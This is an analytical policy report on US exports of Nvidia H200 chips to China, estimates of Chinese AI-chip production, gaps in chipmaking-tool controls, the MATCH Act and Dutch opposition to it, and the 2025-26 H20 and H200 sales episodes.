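Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 percent of the market, and Cambricon had 5 percent.

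These are shares of chips, not of computing power, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, as 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Estimates also conflict. Huawei head Eric Xu claimed around the end of September that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

IDC's numbers don't establish the rate at which renewed Nvidia sales would displace Huawei's. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by up to 270,000, about half that number, but Huawei was already expanding. If it sold everything it could make in both years, its shipments would have grown just as much had Nvidia's stayed level. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips, far below Chinese demand, which suggests that it was short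 of chips that year too.

### Dies without memory

China is short of logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, according to 数独社. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck for Huawei. No Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), and Huawei ships its own HBM without naming its source. The Chinese memory maker CXMT began early production of HBM3e, the type used in the H200, this year. Cambricon and others are testing it, and 数独社 expects the first commercial products in 2027 at the earliest.

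Logic dies may be less scarce than the estimate of 2.6 million accelerators implies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough to no longer limit Huawei's output. If each wafer holds about 80 large dies and 30 percent of them work, that is 17 million good dies a year. At two dies per accelerator, 2.6 million accelerators would need fewer than a third of those dies. SMIC also makes phone chips on these lines, and its real yield may be much lower. Still, the calculation fits Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit.

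The displacement rate is close to zero whichever part is scarcest. An H200 arrives with its memory attached, so it uses none of the memory, wafers or packaging available to Chinese chipmakers.

The American rule of November 2026 has probably made the shortage worse. It restricts rented computing abroad, which supplies roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate in Kok and colleagues. Some of those companies will now look for chips at home. The rule also affects ordinary chips. Chinese designers could previously have a chip made abroad at 16nm or finer without a licence if the fab or packaging company certified that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) explains that the rule ended this option for Chinese designers, so some new phone, car and networking chips may have to move to mainland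 fabs, where they could compete with accelerators for capacity.

### How far Huawei is behind

DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The gap is smaller on paper. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of the chips, performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That is about 780 trillion per chip, or 79 percent of the 989 trillion that Nvidia quotes for 16-bit operations on both the H100 and the H200. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, so the 910C falls further behind it on work that moves a lot of data.

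Estimates of the newer Ascend 950's performance differ. Epoch AI puts it at roughly half that of an H100, while Tom's Hardware places one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. The chips are hard to compare partly because the 950PR can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 do not support natively. 4-bit calculations are faster but less precise, and developers use them more for running models than for training them.

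McGuire argues that Huawei's chips are too weak and too few to match Nvidia's. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from 2025, he estimated that Nvidia's best chip was already about four times as powerful as Huawei's. From the two companies' published plans, he calculated that the chip Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's chip of that year. If both companies made only their best chips, Huawei would need about 200 million in 2027 to match Nvidia's total computing power. He estimated that this would take 11 million wafers, assuming that 30 percent of dies work and 75 percent survive packaging. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have advanced capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or 960,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of what Huawei would need.

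Epoch AI's newer estimates also show a wide gap. The group expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

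ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* objects that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy, which is to connect many weaker ones. McGuire had already assumed that Huawei could do this without losing any performance, but argued that it still has to make the chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity as comparable Nvidia systems, although ITIF thinks China can supply the power.

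Critics of chip sales have underestimated how many accelerators Huawei could ship. McGuire cited a news report that Huawei would make 600,000 in 2026, and it shipped nearly that many in six months. AI Frontiers cited forecasts that Huawei's production would fall this year unless it could import more HBM. 数独社 now expects Huawei to deliver more than 1.3 million. Some of these chips may contain parts Huawei had stockpiled, but its customers still got the chips.

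Estimates of displacement should compare Chinese chip production with Chinese demand, rather than with Nvidia's worldwide production. By 数独社's figures, Huawei and its Chinese rivals can already meet about 60 percent of that demand. They could run out of buyers at home while still producing far less than Nvidia.

### What 880,000 H200s would add

Suppose China receives 880,000 H200s, close to the 900,000 that CNAS thought the January 2026 rule would allow. Each can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting for data, so assume that the chips achieve 40 percent of it. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform:

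880,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.0 × 10^27 operations

If China produces the estimated 2.6 million chips in 2026 and each counts as half an H200, its output would equal 1.3 million H200s. Those chips would perform about 4.4 × 10^27 operations in the same 100 days.

| Case | Chinese output (H200-equivalents) | Output plus imports | Operations in 100 days | Gain from sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
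| No sales | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 | 4.4 × 10^27 | – |
| d = 0 | 1,300,000 | 2,180,000 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 68% |
| d = 0.25 | 1,080,000 | 1,960,000 | 6.7 × 10^27 | 51% |
| d = 0.5 | 860,000 | 1,740,000 | 5.9 × 10^27 | 34% |

Even if half of the imported computing power replaced Chinese production, the sale would raise China's new supply for the year by a third. In that case, Chinese companies would make 880,000 fewer chips. A loss that severe is hard to imagine while buyers are waiting a year for chips.

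The table probably understates the gain. The 2.6 million figure is an estimate of capacity, and IDC's data imply that the five largest Chinese suppliers shipped only about 940,000 chips in the first half of the year. If Chinese companies finished 1.3 million chips in 2026 and d were zero, the H200s would more than double the supply. Chinese chips may also achieve less than 40 percent of their rated speed because their software is less mature. But no single company would own all these chips or use them in one training run.

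### Lower prices and lost practice

Imports can hurt Huawei even if it still sells every chip it makes. Chinese chip designers can charge high prices while accelerators are scarce. A large delivery of H200s would let customers negotiate lower prices, leaving the designers less money for research and future production.

Cambricon could withstand quite a lot of price competition from imported H200s. Its third-quarter report for 2026 shows revenue of 3.53 billion yuan and a profit of 1.40 billion, after spending 523 million on research. If H200 imports had forced it to cut prices by 20 percent while it sold the same number of chips, it could still have paid for all its research and made a profit of about 700 million, half of what it reported.

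H200 sales could divert a lot of money from Huawei to Nvidia. At an assumed $30,000 each, 880,000 H200s would cost $26 billion. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Huawei based its forecast on orders it already had. When a customer buys from Nvidia instead, Huawei loses revenue only if it can't sell the same chips to someone else.

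Engineers raise a fab's yield by running wafers, finding out why dies fail and adjusting the process. Imports would therefore slow SMIC's learning if they left its production lines idle, but not if its fabs stayed full.

The effect on investment could come sooner, because a new fab takes years to build. Companies planning their 2028 capacity now must guess how many customers they will have then. If they expected Nvidia to sell freely in China for the next decade, they might build less, even though they can sell everything they make today. Washington's record gives them little reason to expect that. ITIF itself notes that China is putting tens of billions of dollars more into its chip industry, so public money could replace some of the lost private investment.

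### The pull of CUDA

The longest-term argument is about software. Nvidia's CUDA supports the most popular tools for building AI models, while Huawei's alternative, CANN, natively supports Huawei's own tool, MindSpore. ITIF argues that developers who leave CUDA may never return, so it sees H200 sales as a chance to keep Chinese companies on American technology before they do the work of switching.

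Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has often complained that export controls forced the company to hand Huawei a $50 billion Chinese market, 凤凰网科技 reports. Sacks also worries about other countries. In a post quoted by AI Frontiers, he warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models together, and that the United States would lose "large parts of the world" unless its own technology was as easy to buy. Switching costs are real even though Nvidia would profit from the sales Huang wants.

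AI Frontiers replies that selling chips does not win customers for American AI models. An Nvidia chip can run any company's model, whereas a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software too. Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024, according to the article, and some of those models now compete with American ones. Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA may protect Nvidia, but it also gives their companies better tools to compete with OpenAI or Google.

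Some Chinese developers are already moving to Huawei. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). One of them, TileLang, is a language for writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. Others handle matrix multiplication and communication between chips. DeepSeek's engineers have spent years tuning this kind of code for Nvidia, and other companies can now build on the Huawei versions. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

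Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them. A Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model after its main training run and usually needs far less computing power than that run. At 60 percent of an H100's speed and the same 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 of these chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly 1/1,500 of the total for the 880,000 H200s. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) reported in July that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

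DeepSeek also wants to train its models on domestic chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that this was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for it as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek seems willing to do the work of moving off CUDA, but its more immediate problem is getting enough chips.

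H200 sales would reduce the urgency of this work but probably not end it. A company that has lost access to Nvidia's chips before has reason to keep a working alternative, and Beijing is pressing companies to use domestic ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip designers are under pressure to supply up to 80 percent of domestic demand. If the government reserves most of the market for them, Nvidia can compete only for the rest, however much developers like CUDA.

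Nvidia's H200s could even increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. A company might train a better model on H200s, attract more users and then buy Ascends to serve them.

### When sales would hold China back

Sales slow Chinese chipmaking if they cause any lasting loss of production. They leave China with less computing power only if the lost production exceeds the computing power that the United States supplied, which is a much harder condition to meet. It requires d to be greater than 1 over time.

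Suppose that 880,000 H200s displace Chinese chips at a rate of 0.25, leaving China with an extra 660,000 H200-equivalents. Suppose also that Chinese production would have doubled from the 2026 estimate to 2.6 million H200-equivalents a year, but lost profits and customers reduce it by 5 percent, or 130,000 a year. The lost production would take about five years to cancel out the gain. If the United States sold the same number every year, lost profits and customers would have to cut Chinese production by a quarter to leave China's annual supply unchanged. Whether selling is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how soon AI has its most important effects, since China gets the H200s first and loses the production later.

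American chip sales would cause a lasting loss of Chinese production only if several conditions held. Chinese chipmakers would need spare capacity, or the expectation of having it soon. Beijing would have to let companies choose Nvidia and refrain from making up Huawei's losses with subsidies. Investors would have to believe that American sales would continue for years. And Chinese fabs would have to be unable to catch up quickly by buying more or better machines, which depends on the tool controls.

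The first of these conditions may arrive soon. 数独社 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China will meet 68 percent of its AI chip demand itself in 2027, up from 45 percent in 2026. As the queues shorten, each imported chip will be more likely to replace a Chinese one. Sales meant to take customers from Huawei would therefore work better in a few years than now, but Beijing would then have less need to allow them.

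## How long chipmaking tools can be withheld

The partial bargain works only if China remains unable to equip its own advanced fabs for years. In one example above, it took about five years for Chinese chipmakers' lost production to equal the H200s the United States had supplied. If China built its own chipmaking tools sooner, it would gain the H200s and lose little production. So far the Netherlands has kept every EUV machine out of China, but Chinese fabs can still buy many DUV machines, along with parts and repairs.

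### What still reaches Chinese fabs

American rules are stricter than Dutch and Japanese ones. McGuire compared them for Congress in November 2025, and the main differences were these:

| Product or service | Can American companies supply it? | Can Dutch and Japanese companies supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | They make none | No |
| Immersion DUV machines | They make none | Some models |
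| Older tools for fabs that make advanced chips | No | Mostly yes |
| Repairs and servicing at those fabs | No | Mostly yes |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Mostly no | Mostly yes |

SMIC makes its 7nm chips with immersion machines, the DUV machines that pass light through water. McGuire says that SMIC South, the fab with China's largest 7nm line, has lost all American technology but kept expanding and raising its yields with tools and maintenance from allied countries. He also cites a congressional investigation into Chinese customers that American toolmakers could not supply. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from those customers more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

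Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, testified at the same hearing. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, gives the example of ASML's NXT:1980i immersion machine. The Dutch government lets some Chinese companies buy it to make older chips, but it can print 7nm chips as well as 28nm ones. According to Ball, buyers stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines. He says China makes all of Huawei's AI chips and all of its high-bandwidth memory on ASML's immersion machines.

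Ball called the result "the worst of both worlds", because American toolmakers lose sales to foreign competitors and China gets the technology anyway. He wanted Washington to try diplomacy first and, if that did not work soon, to use the foreign direct product rule against allied toolmakers.

Parts are a less visible gap in the export controls. Chinese toolmakers can no longer buy most American parts, but toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several suppliers, and Japan is one of the two largest sources of these parts. Ball says American and allied companies may even sell China some parts for EUV machines.

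The US government has also restricted sales to individual Chinese companies. In April 2026 it sent toolmakers letters halting their shipments to Hua Hong, another large chipmaker. Such letters take effect without a new regulation, but they bind only the companies that receive them, so foreign competitors can take over the orders.

### Ninety machines in one year

In 2024, while these gaps were still open, the three big American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML sold it more than $11.5 billion, and Tokyo Electron sold it more than $5.5 billion. McGuire says China bought 90 immersion DUV machines that year, 70 percent of ASML's total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

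In *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 study, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimated how many wafers those machines could support. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. Running nonstop, each would make about 2.4 million exposures a year, and all 90 together would make 216 million. A 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the machines from 2024 alone could support several million 7nm-class wafers.

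That estimate looks a little high, but the conclusion holds under more cautious assumptions. If each wafer needs 100 exposures, all on immersion machines, and the machines run at 60 percent of their maximum speed, they could still process about 1.3 million wafers a year. SemiAnalysis's forecast of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 implies 720,000. Chinese companies spread the machines across many fabs, including ones that make memory and older chips. Even so, a ban on new immersion machines would have little immediate effect because China already has several hundred.

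AEI blames slow coordination for the stockpile. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but the Dutch government didn't extend its controls to more immersion machines and to inspection tools until September 2024. China now accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, down from more than a third in 2024. Its share may have fallen because it has already bought most of what it wanted, but strong demand from other countries could also explain the drop.

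The stockpile will not let China match TSMC. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. McGuire thinks the tool controls have widened the gap from two generations of chips in 2019 to three in 2025. Part of the widening comes from TSMC's progress, but SMIC would have found it much easier to follow with EUV lithography.

To close the gap, AEI would have regulators judge a lithography machine by its capabilities, such as how precisely it aligns one layer with the next. Much now depends on which chips the buyer says it will make. AEI would also apply a presumption of denial to all of China, because companies not on the Entity List can buy machines that listed ones cannot. China might respond by importing restricted components separately and assembling the machines itself. AEI accepts this risk but thinks assembling a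 lithography machine is much harder than buying one.

### Engineers and spare parts

The immersion machines China already owns need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to AEI. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes more constant work by full-time staff from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help all the machines would stop working within a year.

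ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would lose most of the engineers who maintain their chipmaking tools if ASML and Tokyo Electron left China. Most of these engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, so the fabs could offer them higher salaries to keep doing the job. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for particular repairs would be harder to replace.

Spare parts are a bigger problem than labour. Fabs have to replace the laser that produces the light in a DUV machine when it wears out. The usual suppliers are Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, and Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of many other parts already circulate. ChinaTalk found that nobody in the industry really knew how this would turn out.

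In 2022 the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs, and those fabs kept running. That casts doubt on predictions that fabs would collapse within a year without servicing for their etching and deposition tools. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML kept servicing its machines and no other company knows them as well.

A country with many machines can also dismantle some to repair others. If China had 300 immersion machines and had to strip a tenth of those remaining each year, it would still have about 177 after five years. Dismantling machines wouldn't work for parts such as lasers, which wear out in every machine at once. A servicing ban would probably reduce Chinese output gradually, and sooner if Japan and the United States also stopped supplying lasers.

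### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, would close most of these gaps. Its Senate sponsor's office says it would ban the sale and servicing anywhere in China of "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot make itself, such as immersion DUV machines (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). It would also cut off foreign equipment and technical support to every facility run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

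The versions introduced in the U.S. Congress gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the Commerce Department imposed U.S. rules on their companies.

On 16 April the sponsors circulated a softer draft of the bill that dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve silicon at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The draft also weakened the presumption that officials would refuse licences for servicing.

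A replacement text followed within days, for a committee meeting on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give allies 240 days, which the Commerce Department could extend once by up to 60 days. Servicing an advanced Chinese fab would require a licence. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an, would be exempt. The text also treats Chinese toolmakers' factories as restricted facilities, so it would stop allied companies from selling them parts.

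The act would expire after five years. Before then, Washington could lift its own controls on an ally's exports once that ally adopted matching rules, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, and in July lawmakers moved to add it and two measures on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). After Tim Scott backed the three measures on 3 December, Faisal expected the final text within days. On 5 December Congress was still working on it and hoped to vote before the holiday recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令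 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

葉 and EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) both give the allies' deadline as 150 days. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, it would fall at the end of May 2027. The House text's 240 days would run to late August, and the extension could move that to late October. Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to buy in the meantime. At the 2024 rate, they could buy another 37 immersion machines in 150 days, or 59 in 240, unless the Netherlands stopped them.

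Passing the MATCH Act would not guarantee strict enforcement. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little more than the law requires, and the wording leaves room for argument over whether Cymer could still supply lasers for machines that ASML would be barred from working on. The White House has also kept some distance from the bill, describing it as Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official quoted by 葉.

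### What the Netherlands and Japan want

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026. It objected to losing control over its export policy and to the cost for ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It also called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

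Dutch ministers had already made two trips to Washington about the MATCH Act by late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). Their language has since become sharper. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could damage the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). By 5 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

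Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own interest, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls were effective and there was no leakage. That is hard to reconcile with McGuire's and Ball's accounts of 7nm production on ASML machines, unless he meant only that companies were obeying the existing rules.

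Part of the resistance is financial. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The company would survive that, but Beijing might also punish it if it obeyed an American order to stop repairs in China. In April, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied outside their own territory, according to People's Daily Online.

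Japan has more companies at risk than the Netherlands but less control over lithography. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same restrictions as ASML. Nikon and Canon make some DUV lithography machines as well as older kinds. Japan tightened its own controls after the January 2023 agreement but still permits most servicing and sales of parts, so its cooperation matters most for keeping components from Chinese toolmakers and lasers from Chinese fabs.

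Washington may be able to force its allies to comply. It has a strong legal claim over machines with Californian light sources, and McGuire says American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs after the December 2024 rule extended controls overseas. ChinaTalk notes that the penalties for a foreign company could include fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. But if Washington cut ASML off from American parts, ASML could not build the EUV machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips. ASML knows that this penalty, the most severe, would hurt the United States badly.

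This kind of pressure on allies failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less trouble with allies, because Washington has been negotiating over chipmaking tools for years and because Europe wanted the pipeline for its energy security. It also points out that the Netherlands and Japan have accepted American jurisdiction when it is used to stop smuggling through other countries.

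The two most useful agreements so far, on EUV in 2019 and DUV in 2023, were both negotiated, though under heavy American pressure. Šefčovič has offered closer coordination through dialogue. The bill may have most of its effect before the deadline, as a threat that persuades the Dutch to adopt a narrower ban of their own.

### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML has warned that a stricter ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. If Chinese fabs can't buy foreign machines, they have to buy domestic ones, which gives Chinese toolmakers revenue and experience. The case for selling chips uses the same logic, so anyone who wants to sell H200s to weaken Huawei has to explain why selling etching machines would not also weaken Chinese toolmakers.

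How long China can be denied chipmaking tools depends on the tool. ChinaTalk says Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers and China could not quickly build enough of them. Banning the foreign versions would delay Chinese fabs somewhat and then leave the market to Chinese suppliers. ASML's argument is fairly good for these tools.

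Lithography is different because China has no good substitute. A fab that cannot buy an immersion machine from ASML makes fewer chips until a Chinese company can build one, which could take years. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines might halt advanced chipmaking in China for some time. Inspection tools may be similar, since McGuire says the five leading firms, two of them non-American, hold the entire market for advanced ones.

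The machines are also unusually hard to copy. The mirrors in an EUV machine are so smooth that, if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. The machine positions wafers to within the width of two or three atoms while accelerating them faster than a fighter jet at take-off. Copying it requires reproducing the work of many specialised suppliers, and a flaw in one component can make the others useless. China's success with solar panels and batteries is therefore a poor guide to how soon it could build these machines.

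Market shares support this view, but the figures are old. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market and 14 percent of China's, according to McGuire. Their share in China had more than doubled since 2020, while controls were tightening but China could still import most tools. This growth doesn't settle the argument, because it could be a response to the controls, to subsidies or to the number of new fabs.

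McGuire also says that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90nm chips, which first appeared in 2004. A ban would have less effect than this suggests, because Chinese fabs would keep their foreign machines and add domestic tools wherever those were good enough. They would need Chinese lithography only to replace ASML machines that failed or to expand.

Denying components to Chinese toolmakers partly answers ASML's objection. A ban on finished tools gives those toolmakers more customers, but they would find it harder to supply them if components were banned too. The House text includes both bans. AEI would leave components until later, which seems a mistake if the aim is to delay Chinese toolmaking as well as chipmaking.

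### A prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had worked on it, using some parts from older ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Those dates are much earlier than ASML's forecast. A year before the report, ASML's chief executive said China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines, which means between 2034 and 2039. The two forecasts partly concern different achievements. A laboratory can make one working chip long before it has a machine that runs all day in a factory, and China could benefit from a machine well below ASML's standard.

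ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV reached the market only in 2019, according to Reuters. China should be faster because it knows the method works and can study existing machines. If it took half as long, it would have commercial chips in 2034, nine years after completing its prototype in early 2025.

China is also working on immersion DUV, which would be useful sooner than EUV. AEI cites a report that SMIC has been testing the first Chinese-made immersion machine. It is designed for 28nm chips, but SMIC could use it for 7nm, as it does with ASML's machines. A reliable version would let China replace its imported machines, which would greatly weaken a DUV ban even if Chinese EUV were still years away.

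### How many years

The evidence suggests that China will not be able to make chips in large numbers with its own EUV machines until some time between 2030 and 2034, roughly four to eight years from now. The 2030 date assumes that the Shenzhen project meets its engineers' expectations and moves into production almost at once. ASML's forecast would justify a longer estimate, but the company made it before the prototype became public.

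There has been no comparable period of denial so far for 7nm chips, because China already has the machines to make them and allied companies still maintain those machines. McGuire expects China to keep its present 7nm production for the foreseeable future if servicing continues. A full ban on immersion machines, parts and repairs might reduce that production over several years. The size of the reduction would depend on how many spare parts Chinese fabs have and how good the new Chinese immersion machine is, and outsiders know little about either.

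How long the tools can be withheld depends almost entirely on US allies, above all the Netherlands. The United States alone could withhold its inspection tools and many components, but Chinese companies can increasingly replace American etching and deposition machines. The Dutch government controls both the ban on EUV exports, which it shows no sign of lifting, and most of the supply of immersion machines. If the United States tried to force a wider ban and the Dutch government resisted, the dispute could endanger cooperation on the existing ban.

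The timing is tight for the partial bargain. If large H200 sales began in 2027 and took five years to reduce China's own chip production by as much as they had supplied, they would reach that point in 2032, when China might already have its own EUV machines. The House version of the MATCH Act would have expired in 2031.

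## What happened when the United States allowed chip sales, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States came close to trying the partial bargain. It let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the much stronger H200, while EUV machines and many other tools stayed off limits to Chinese fabs. Chinese companies bought far fewer chips than Washington would have allowed, mainly because Beijing limited their purchases. Both governments kept changing their rules, so nobody could plan on steady sales. China made no commitment about AI in return for access to the chips.

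### The H20, banned and then allowed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China because buyers might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and parts it no longer needed.

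People disagreed about the H20 partly because it computes slowly but has fast memory. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than a sixth as many as the H200, but its memory moves data more than 80 percent as fast. That makes it much better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Congress that the H20 was still among the best chips for running models, according to Axios. ITIF's Daniel Castro replied that Nvidia had built the chip to comply with the rules, and that blocking it anyway "sent the wrong signal" to companies.

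In July, after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia said it would get its licences. The first licences came in August, after it agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue.

By then Beijing had also raised objections. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or switch it off remotely. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act had proposed in May. The bill gave Chinese officials a good reason to ask about backdoors, whether or not they believed the H20 was unsafe. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

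China then restricted purchases without publishing a ban. Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and told some to stop ordering it. In September the regulator told large technology companies to drop another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

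In August Nvidia said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in late October. It sold about $50 million, so Washington's 15 percent share would have come to $7.5 million at most. Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the shortfall.

China's response to the H20 is weak evidence of how it would treat a better chip. Lutnick had said publicly that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip, and Washington had banned it three months before allowing it again. A company could reasonably have avoided the H20 for either reason, even if Beijing had said nothing.

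### A better chip, for a fee

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent. He said Xi Jinping had responded positively. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, but the H200 had nearly seven times the processing speed of the H20.

Sacks had supported the decision as a way to make Huawei face American competition in China, but four days after the announcement he was no longer sure it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He was relying on news reports, and the licensing rule did not exist yet, so his remark describes Beijing's first reaction, not what Chinese companies wanted to buy.

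The US government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes how this works. The easier licensing policy covers only chips exported from the United States, but most H200s come from Taiwan. A seller therefore has to bring them into the United States first and pay the tariff, which the government does not refund when the chips leave again. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt.

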